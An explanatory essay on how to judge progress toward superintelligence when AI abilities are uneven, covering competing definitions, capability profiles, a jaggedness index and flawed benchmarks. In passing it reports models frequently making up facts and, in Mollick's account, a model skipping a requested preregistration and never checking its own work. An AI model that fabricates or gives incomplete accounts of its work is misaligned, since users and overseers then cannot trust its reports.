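# How to evaluate progress toward superintelligence when AI capabilities are uneven

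## What superintelligence means and how AI ability is uneven

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans across cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower milestone, a system that matches humans across the same range of work. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to build AGI in the coming decade, and some forecasters expect superintelligence to follow.

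Progress toward superintelligence is hard to measure because AI ability rises unevenly. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, as Metz (2026) recounts in the newspaper article *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, leading chatbots told a man who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away that he should walk. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A system's capability profile lists its score for each ability, and a jagged profile has peaks above the level of experts and valleys below that of ordinary people. Whether such a profile is close to superintelligence depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence.

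### Definitions of superintelligence

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted by Wikipedia, it defines a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The breadth requirement excludes a program like Fritz, which beats people at chess but can do nothing else. Bostrom has also used a looser wording, which Wilks (2019) quotes in a critical lecture: intellects that greatly outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version allows more gaps because it requires only "many" domains, but it explicitly compares AI with the best human minds, whereas "humans" in the first version could mean the average person.

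Bostrom also distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, and even these idealised systems have uneven strengths. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them. A speed superintelligence thinks so fast that the outside world seems slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that humans in practice can't, but it isn't necessarily better at the things they can do.

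*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a grid to replace this sort of wording. It rates a system on performance (how it compares with people at a task) and generality (the range of tasks it covers). The performance levels are Emerging (roughly an unskilled human), Competent (at least the 50th percentile), Expert (90th), Exceptional (99th) and Superhuman (better than 100% of humans). The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A system that is both Superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, the lowest general level. It placed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the Superhuman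 level among narrow systems.

Although the grid defines its human comparison precisely, it leaves the tasks vague. A rating reflects minimum performance over "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too. The grid also has only two levels of generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are; *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts their objection to the binary version. At the top of the performance scale, outperforming "100% of humans" means beating a different person on each task, because no one is best at everything, but even a tiny margin would count.

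A later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a far higher bar. It uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The report fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard, and because experts with no cut-off could in principle build an ASI and use it to solve the problem.

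Behind this informal account stands a formal measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance over every computable task μ, with more weight on simpler tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the reward the agent can expect in task μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the task. Nobody can compute this sum. Genewein and colleagues use it conceptually, to argue that intelligence is a continuum on which the exact positions of AGI and ASI matter less than that they are far apart. They add that the measure can rise smoothly with computing power (given ideal algorithms) while a real system's performance stays uneven across real tasks.

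The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a ladder of milestones:

- An Automated Coder can do all the coding of an AGI project and replace its entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It makes human AI researchers obsolete.
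- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the project's top human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An ASI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definition of ASI puts a number on "greatly". Write m for the median professional's score, b for the best human's and a for the system's. The condition is a − b ≥ 2(b − m), or a ≥ 3b − 2m. If the median professional scores 60 on some test and the best human 90, an ASI needs 150, so a test with a maximum score of 100 couldn't show that a system qualifies. The milestones also differ in scope. The first three concern only AI research, while the last two concern nearly everything, and the AI Futures Project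 calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough. A system with uneven abilities could in principle reach the third milestone and still be far from the fourth.

*Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference page by Yudkowsky, probably gives the strictest definition. It requires a system to beat all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, or to play optimally where nobody can do better, as in noughts and crosses.

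| Account | Whom the system must beat | By how much | Over what range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in Wikipedia | "humans" | "greatly" | virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom, in Wilks | the best current human minds | "greatly" | many very general cognitive domains |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | every human, task by task | any margin | most non-physical tasks, share left open |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts over ten years | reliably, and about ten times faster | virtually all tasks and domains |
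| AI Futures Project | the best humans | twice the gap from best to median professional | virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Yudkowsky | all humans | a significant margin, or optimal play | all cognitive domains |

Definitions of AGI vary in the same ways. OpenAI's charter has "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves the humans unspecified. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance altogether and defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" conceals at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.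 He then ran one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, through several families of definition. Only the performance-based family certified it. (He picked the definitions and did the scoring alone, so this is more of a demonstration than a finding.)

Even people who use the same definition can disagree about whether a model meets it. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not, because it could not yet do some useful cognitive tasks that people can, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

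The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further, arguing that there may be no "human level". People differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work, and a machine's abilities may not correlate the way a person's do. So even if we set a human level for each ability, AI would be far above some and well below others.

### Where the idea of jaggedness comes from

Researchers noticed that machine abilities were uneven before the term "jaggedness" was used for it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning takes a computer relatively little computation, while basic perception takes a great deal. Moravec's paradox is that the order of tasks from easy to hard differs between people and machines. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) connects this paradox to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model,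 which handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

The term "jagged" for uneven AI ability dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported a field experiment with management consultants. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI assistance substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua's group called the boundary between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier". People couldn't tell which side a task fell on from how difficult it seemed. A year later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote of "jagged intelligence". He said that AI does some things extremely well by human standards and fails catastrophically at others, and that it isn't always obvious which is which. He contrasted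 this with people, whose abilities tend to grow together from birth to adulthood.

In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure uneven ability. Their baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. People are uneven too, so the test is whether a model's strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. A model that follows it is smooth, even if it is better or worse than people throughout. A model that departs from it is jagged, and the paper offers an index of how far it departs.

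AI ability is uneven at two quite different scales, and the same word now covers both, which can cause confusion. Morris and colleagues compare whole abilities, such as mathematics and visual reasoning. Gans describes much smaller holes within an area of competence, where a small change in phrasing or formatting turns success into failure and the user can't tell beforehand. A profile with a dozen entries would reveal a weakness in visual reasoning but not the holes Gans describes, because each entry is an average over them.

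### Why abilities come out uneven

One explanation for this unevenness is that the training method works better in some fields than in others. Developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model works through thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer. This suits mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and programming, where code passes or fails a test. It works less well in philosophy, creative writing and some of the sciences, where, as Metz notes, good and bad are harder to define. Training data is also uneven, because the internet records what people do in the digital world but comparatively little of what happens in the physical world.

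The theoretical paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) states the argument about rewards mathematically. It treats training as a finite budget of updates, spread over directions that matter for different capabilities. It proves that if the updates keep concentrating in a few directions, the gains must differ between capabilities by at least a certain amount. It also predicts that making a model bigger under the same narrow objective won't necessarily make its abilities more even, but that adding objectives for neglected abilities can revive them. These results hold within the model of training that the paper assumes, and how well that model describes a frontier system is an open question.

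*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) offers some experimental evidence from a much smaller setting. In a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires, so they can't say where a failure starts. The paper instead uses an artificial task with two known layers, where layer A computes five sums from a board of records and layer B builds on A. Networks that learned B also learned an uneven version of A, which accounted for part of their failures on B. The experiments also distinguished several things that "knowing" A could mean. A network can hold A in a form that researchers can read out, yet not compute it exactly. It can also compute A but fail to pass it on to the final prediction, or lose it in later training. Even when an exact A reached the prediction, some errors in B remained. More than one mechanism therefore produces jaggedness even in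 a toy network, and I expect the causes in a frontier model to be at least as complicated.

The remaining explanation is that people judge AI against human abilities. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" because an AI profile looks jagged to the extent that it differs from the human one. Measured against some other profile, the human one would look jagged. The unevenness still matters, since people built jobs and exams around human patterns of ability. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short test because one skill often predicts ability at similar skills. Such a test also assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised large portions of the internet, and neither assumption is safe for an AI system.

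### What the gaps look like now

Earlier gaps in AI ability were easy to demonstrate. Chatbots miscounted the letter R in "strawberry", an error that came up in a Sana Labs interview with Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at work. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to problems from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems of this kind than on the originals.

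In the November 2026 issue of his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which he had tried before its launch, to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He took AGI to mean a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. He had already used the phrase "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considered those models superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough in others that users needed expertise to tell which was which.

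Fable fully succeeded at some of the new tasks. For example, Mollick asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. The keyboard had no public instructions as far as he could tell, so Fable read the code of the two apps that control it and produced six working games on the first try.

The other examples are more revealing. When asked to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable built a site covering 35 major works. Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It noticed none of these problems itself, though each took only minutes to fix once Mollick complained.

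The same thing happened with original research. Fable wrote a paper finding that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, and the preregistration he had asked for never properly happened. When told to launch a business, Fable screened 22 ideas and used the public agendas of 201 local governments to design a plausible service. Mollick stopped before launch because he worried that the business would charge people and deliver nothing good in return. The plan also depended on infrastructure that did not exist yet.

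The model lacks taste, judgment and the habit of checking its own work. These gaps are harder to spot than a chatbot's miscount of three letters. It takes a reader of poetry to notice that a reading ignores the poet, and a 182-page paper takes days to judge; Mollick says that no human, himself included, has fully checked its results. He admits that he sometimes couldn't tell a weakness in the model from his own failure to say what he wanted. A test with an answer key will mostly miss such gaps. His evidence is limited because one enthusiastic expert chose the tasks and no human attempted them under the same conditions. I'd trust it more as a description of the failures than as a measure of how common they are.

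### Whether the unevenness will last

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks the unevenness is shrinking. "The valleys in the technology are closing," he told Metz, who adds that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have gone and that companies will find and fix others. Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that unhumanlike failures have persisted as the systems improved. She cites Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and considers the problem fundamental. Morris and colleagues likewise call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and ways of scaling them. Their support is fairly thin. They cite work on abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow, which other researchers dispute, and a 2013 result on blind spots in neural networks, but neither shows that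 the weaknesses must remain.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks provide evidence for both camps. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, people average 64.2%. Morris and colleagues list 41% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If scores keep climbing, a benchmark reaches saturation, where top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In March 2026 Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of hundreds of game-like puzzles without instructions. Metz reports that average untrained people can solve all of them, but that the leading systems of the time mastered none. Such scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Morris and colleagues compare bare models with unaided people, and warn that tools could substantially change how both perform.

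So one valley closed between one model and the next, as Imas's view would predict, and a new kind of task then exposed another, as Sutskever's would. The main question is whether filling one valley helps with the next. If rewards and data are the main cause, broader training should raise scores on kinds of task that no developer has seen yet. If models generalise badly, each unfamiliar task will start near the bottom again, however quickly scores climb afterwards. A model's first score on a new kind of task, before anyone has had time to train for it, is therefore the best way to tell these explanations apart.

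## Comparing a system with people, ability by ability

A single benchmark can expose one gap in a system's abilities, but researchers need a capability profile to see the whole pattern. To build one, they choose a list of abilities, test the system on tasks for each, and convert the results to a common scale, because raw scores on different tests aren't comparable. A model that gets 88% on one benchmark and 41% on another could be equally good at both if the second is harder. The common scale is usually human performance, so the shape of a profile depends partly on which people the researchers compare the system with. It also depends on the abilities they list and the test conditions.

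### Choosing the abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century dividing human intelligence into parts, and the main frameworks for AI borrow from their work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, name ten cognitive faculties. Eight of them are basic:

- Perception: taking in and processing information from the senses.
- Generation: producing speech, text, movements or actions on a computer.
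- Attention: focusing on one part of a scene, a thought or a task.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge or skills.
- Memory: storing information and retrieving it later.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
- Executive functions: planning, holding back impulses, and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. The list covers what a system can do but doesn't specify how.

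Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult and take their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern intelligence tests draw. Psychologists developed the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when the same people tend to do well on them. The groupings therefore reflect how abilities vary among people. An AI system's abilities needn't vary together in the same way, so a strong result on one test in a domain may poorly predict its results on the others.

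The two lists overlap on memory, reasoning and perception, but they differ enough that the same model could look stronger under one than under the other. Hendrycks and colleagues treat general knowledge, literacy and mathematics as separate abilities, and language models learn a great deal about these from their training data. Burnell and colleagues put world knowledge under memory, and list metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition separately. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) only as small parts of the reasoning domain, together worth three points out of a hundred. They also give a tenth of the total score to speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

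An example in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) supports giving metacognition and flexibility their own entries. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly proposed chess positions that failed. It is an excellent programmer, and it had already imported chess libraries that could check whether a position was valid, but it persisted with its original strategy. A profile limited to coding skill and knowledge of chess wouldn't explain this failure. (The paper concedes that a later release may well fix this particular case.)

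A profile can also list practical skills, such as writing and coding, or the tasks people use AI for. Morris and colleagues expect users to find skills easier to interpret than cognitive faculties. But lists of skills are long (the US government's occupational database has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills), and they change as jobs change. Morris and colleagues also warn that evaluators who use a list of human faculties may overlook skills that only machines have, which would be a serious omission in a measure of progress toward superintelligence.

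### Placing a system among people

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for measuring their ten faculties. A system first does a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and a third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the US. For each faculty, the evaluators then work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

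The paper illustrates this with three hypothetical systems. It describes a system that falls below the median on even one faculty as having "significant cognitive weaknesses". This standard is stricter than it sounds, because half the sample falls below the median on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would exceed the median on all of them. But people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to one in eleven. Most of the sample would still count as having a significant weakness, so a system that exceeds the median on every faculty has a more even profile than the typical person.

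Percentiles are less informative near the top of the human range, and they can't show how far a system exceeds it. A sample of 1,000 people has only ten in the top 1%, and a system that narrowly beats all 1,000 gets the same percentile as one that beats them by an enormous margin. A representative sample would also include few of the top experts used as the standard for superintelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a highly representative sample probably won't capture the full range of human ability, and say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

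*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested a range of models on adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults. Many results bunched at the top or bottom of the scale, so the test could not track further progress. The study then used harder tasks and scaled each model's scores against those of other models. This made the test sensitive to progress again, but the scores no longer compared models with people.

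The protocol also needs tests that mostly don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas are public, so models may have trained on them. Google DeepMind ran a public contest in March and April 2026 to design tests for these four faculties and for executive functions, with results due on 1 June, according to the Japanese news article *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか* (@IT, 2026). Even with better tests, each placement would be uncertain, because a test meant for attention may partly measure something else and a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

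### Scoring against a fixed standard

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the need for a human sample by building the human standard into the tasks. Each of their ten domains is worth ten points, which they divide among narrower abilities. They describe the tasks for each ability, with examples, and anyone can then judge whether a system can do them. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
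|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The clearest gap is in long-term memory storage, where both models score 0. Its tasks include recalling what a user discussed yesterday and applying a user's corrections in later sessions without a reminder. Reasoning improved most, from 0 to 7, and the newer model still loses points on induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback).

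The scoring is coarse, however. Both models get 0 of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts because both frequently make things up, so the table can't show whether GPT-5 does so less often. The scores also depend on how abilities are divided into domains. GPT-5 handles long documents much better than GPT-4, but this gain counts toward reading rather than working memory. In mathematics, the maximum score of 10 means mastery of material up to calculus, and a model that proves new theorems would get the same score. The method can therefore show that a weakness has been fixed, but not how far a strength extends past the maximum.

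The two frameworks also treat workarounds differently. Developers often make up for missing long-term memory with a very large context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent can then reread an entire codebase instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and want to test for the underlying ability, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues, who measure what a system accomplishes, would presumably give it credit. Burnell and colleagues' approach is the better guide to what the system can do now if the workaround holds up on real work, but Hendrycks and colleagues will have identified the weakness earlier if it fails as tasks get longer.

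### Measuring what a task demands

A third approach puts tasks and systems on the same scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* because an average score doesn't predict success on any particular question. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an invitational mathematics exam for American school students. We can't use that score to predict whether the model will solve a given AIME problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

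Their solution is a set of 18 scales, each with a written guide for rating a question's demands. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unfamiliar the question is) and volume (how much of it there is). Levels run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In the Sally-Anne test, for example, a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. That question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions on all 18 scales.

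The system then answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers plot the system's success rate against demand and reduce the curve to one ability estimate. Suppose a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Researchers can use these profiles to predict that the system will probably fail and to explain why, since the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

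Two of the extra scales, volume and atypicality, help separate real difficulty from artefacts of test design. Suppose an exercise contains ten simple additions and is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such exercises. The exercise looks hard, but it takes no more arithmetic skill than a single addition, and the volume scale records that the extra difficulty comes from the number of additions. The atypicality scale identifies familiar questions, which can look easier than they are because a model may answer them from memory.

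Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on questions from 63 tasks. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Predictions based on the demand ratings beat those from methods that learn directly from the questions' text, especially on new benchmarks. The researchers also found that many benchmarks don't cleanly measure what their designers claim, because the questions also require other abilities or don't cover every level of difficulty.

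A profile built this way doesn't shift when new models appear or when a benchmark becomes too easy. In principle the scales have no upper limit, which is an advantage over percentiles. But the written guides put everything from level 5 upwards into one category, so someone would have to define the higher levels before the scales could measure how far beyond level 5 a system is.

### A number for unevenness

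The index that Morris and colleagues propose reduces a whole profile to one number. For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human mean. They then clip it at a limit C, for which they suggest 3:

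z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

If a model is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task, J is 0. Results above and below the mean don't cancel out, because the formula squares each distance from the mean.

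Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two benchmarks. For the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam with 15 problems, they use a human mean of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. For ARC-AGI-1, a visual reasoning test, they use a mean of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the AIME, for a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and 41% on ARC-AGI-1, for a z-score of (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02.

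| Model | Maths, z-score | Visual reasoning, z-score | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and its abilities are more even, with J lower by about 0.60. Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to show how the method works, and there are good reasons not to draw further conclusions from them.

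With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini's mathematics score rose by 0.30 between the models and its visual reasoning score by 1.49, so the visual reasoning benchmark accounts for the whole fall in J. A different second test could have reversed the trend. More tasks would make the index steadier, but it would still depend on the mix, since five programming tests and one vision test would give a different J from one of each.

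The two human baselines also describe different populations. AIME candidates have qualified through earlier competitions, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures describe people in general. Most adults would solve very few AIME problems, so compared with them, both Gemini models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the gain there would disappear. J would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

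Comparing a system with ordinary adults shows whether it has the abilities that most people share. Comparing it with experts is more relevant to whether it could replace a specialist or cause harm that requires a specialist's skill. Evidence about superintelligence requires at least the comparison with experts, but some abilities have no obvious experts. If a profile uses ordinary adults for some abilities and experts for others, some of the differences it shows between abilities will come from the choice of people.

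Test ceilings also distort J. A perfect AIME score of 15 gives a z-score of 2.50, and 100% on ARC-AGI-1 gives 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have a J of 0.47 and count as somewhat jagged, even though it showed no weakness on either. The difference arises only because a perfect score is more standard deviations above the human mean on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1.

### What clipping hides

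Without clipping, one extremely high score would dominate the index, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite value. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest setting it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people (a z-score of about 2.3 or 3.1).

But clipping removes the information that matters most for studying superintelligence. A system 3.1 standard deviations above the human mean and a system 30 above it both enter the formula as 3. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median professional, the AI Futures Project's definition puts the threshold for an ASI at 12. With C set at 3, an ASI would get the same score as the best human, and so would a system somewhat worse than the best human.

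Clipping can also make a model look more even while the gaps between its abilities grow. Suppose a model's unclipped z-scores on two tasks rise from 4 and 0 to 20 and 2, which widens the gap from 4 to 18. After clipping, the scores go from 3 and 0 to 3 and 2, so J falls from 1.5 to 0.5. This will happen with any system whose strongest abilities have passed the human range while its weakest are still improving, and AI may be heading that way. A falling J would then be evidence that the weakest abilities are improving, but not that the system is becoming more even overall.

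Morris and colleagues mention an alternative that replaces the mean and standard deviation with medians, which extreme values affect much less. This would avoid the fixed limit, but resistance to outliers is a questionable advantage in a measure of superhuman ability, because the outliers are often what matters. The simplest remedy is to publish the unclipped scores next to the index.

### How test conditions move a profile

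A model's score depends on the conditions under which it is tested. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of game-like puzzles without instructions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any provider, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model has available as it works.

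Astra's score for learning an unfamiliar game is therefore well short of perfect in one set of results and almost perfect in the other. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like result. The other score is better evidence of what the complete system can do. It is harder to decide which score to compare with people's, because people keep track of what they have tried without any special software. The added features could be seen as giving the model something every human player already has, or as doing part of the task for it.

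Researchers at the same company disagree about whether to test models with tools. Morris and colleagues leave tools out, though they see value in testing complete systems too. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the system with its built-in tools, since developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Changing the amount of reasoning can also raise or lower scores. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites work in which extra computing steps reduced accuracy.

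Errors in a test can produce low scores that don't reflect a model's ability. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Epoch AI, a research group, found many errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, released in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

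SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, had two problems that distorted scores in opposite directions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 138 tasks make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its tasks were flawed, and a perfect programmer might have been unable to score much above 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. The two errors partly offset each other, but the final score doesn't show by how much.

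Testing people under the same conditions, as Burnell and colleagues insist, helps with the first kind of error. Experts who take the same flawed test also lose marks for correct answers, so comparing the system with them is fairer than comparing it with an assumed score of 100%. This doesn't help with memorised answers, for which evaluators need private questions or, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, reworded versions of the public ones.

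### Profiles of recent models

Models have changed a great deal since GPT-5, but no published profile appears to compare a late-2026 model with a measured human sample on all ten faculties. *AwarenessBench* (September 2026) provides more partial evidence. It scores models on a range of cognitive functions and finds that each model's scores vary markedly from one function to another. Scores on the same function also differ markedly between models, so a gap in one company's model is weak evidence of a gap in AI generally.

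*CogGym* (September 2026) measures how closely the answers of 50 language models follow people's answers in 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, drawn from 100 cognitive science papers. It uses R², the share of the variation in human answers that a model's answers account for. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. The practical ceiling is 0.92 to 0.95, which is how reliably one half of the human participants matches the other half. Newer and larger models come closer to it, but they have improved more slowly here than in mathematics and coding.

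These results fit the view that AI has advanced further in formal subjects than in common sense, but R² measures how closely a model's answers match people's rather than how good they are. A model with better judgment than people would also give different answers from theirs. To learn whether a model with a low R² is worse than people, evaluators would have to check whose answers were right.

The latest models have also taken a test of very simple skills. Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to measure reliability with 544 short prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The prompts cover 20 basic capabilities, such as counting, reading and following directions (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). They form 136 families, each with one question and three variations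 in wording, objects or layout, and the exam rewards models that are right every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

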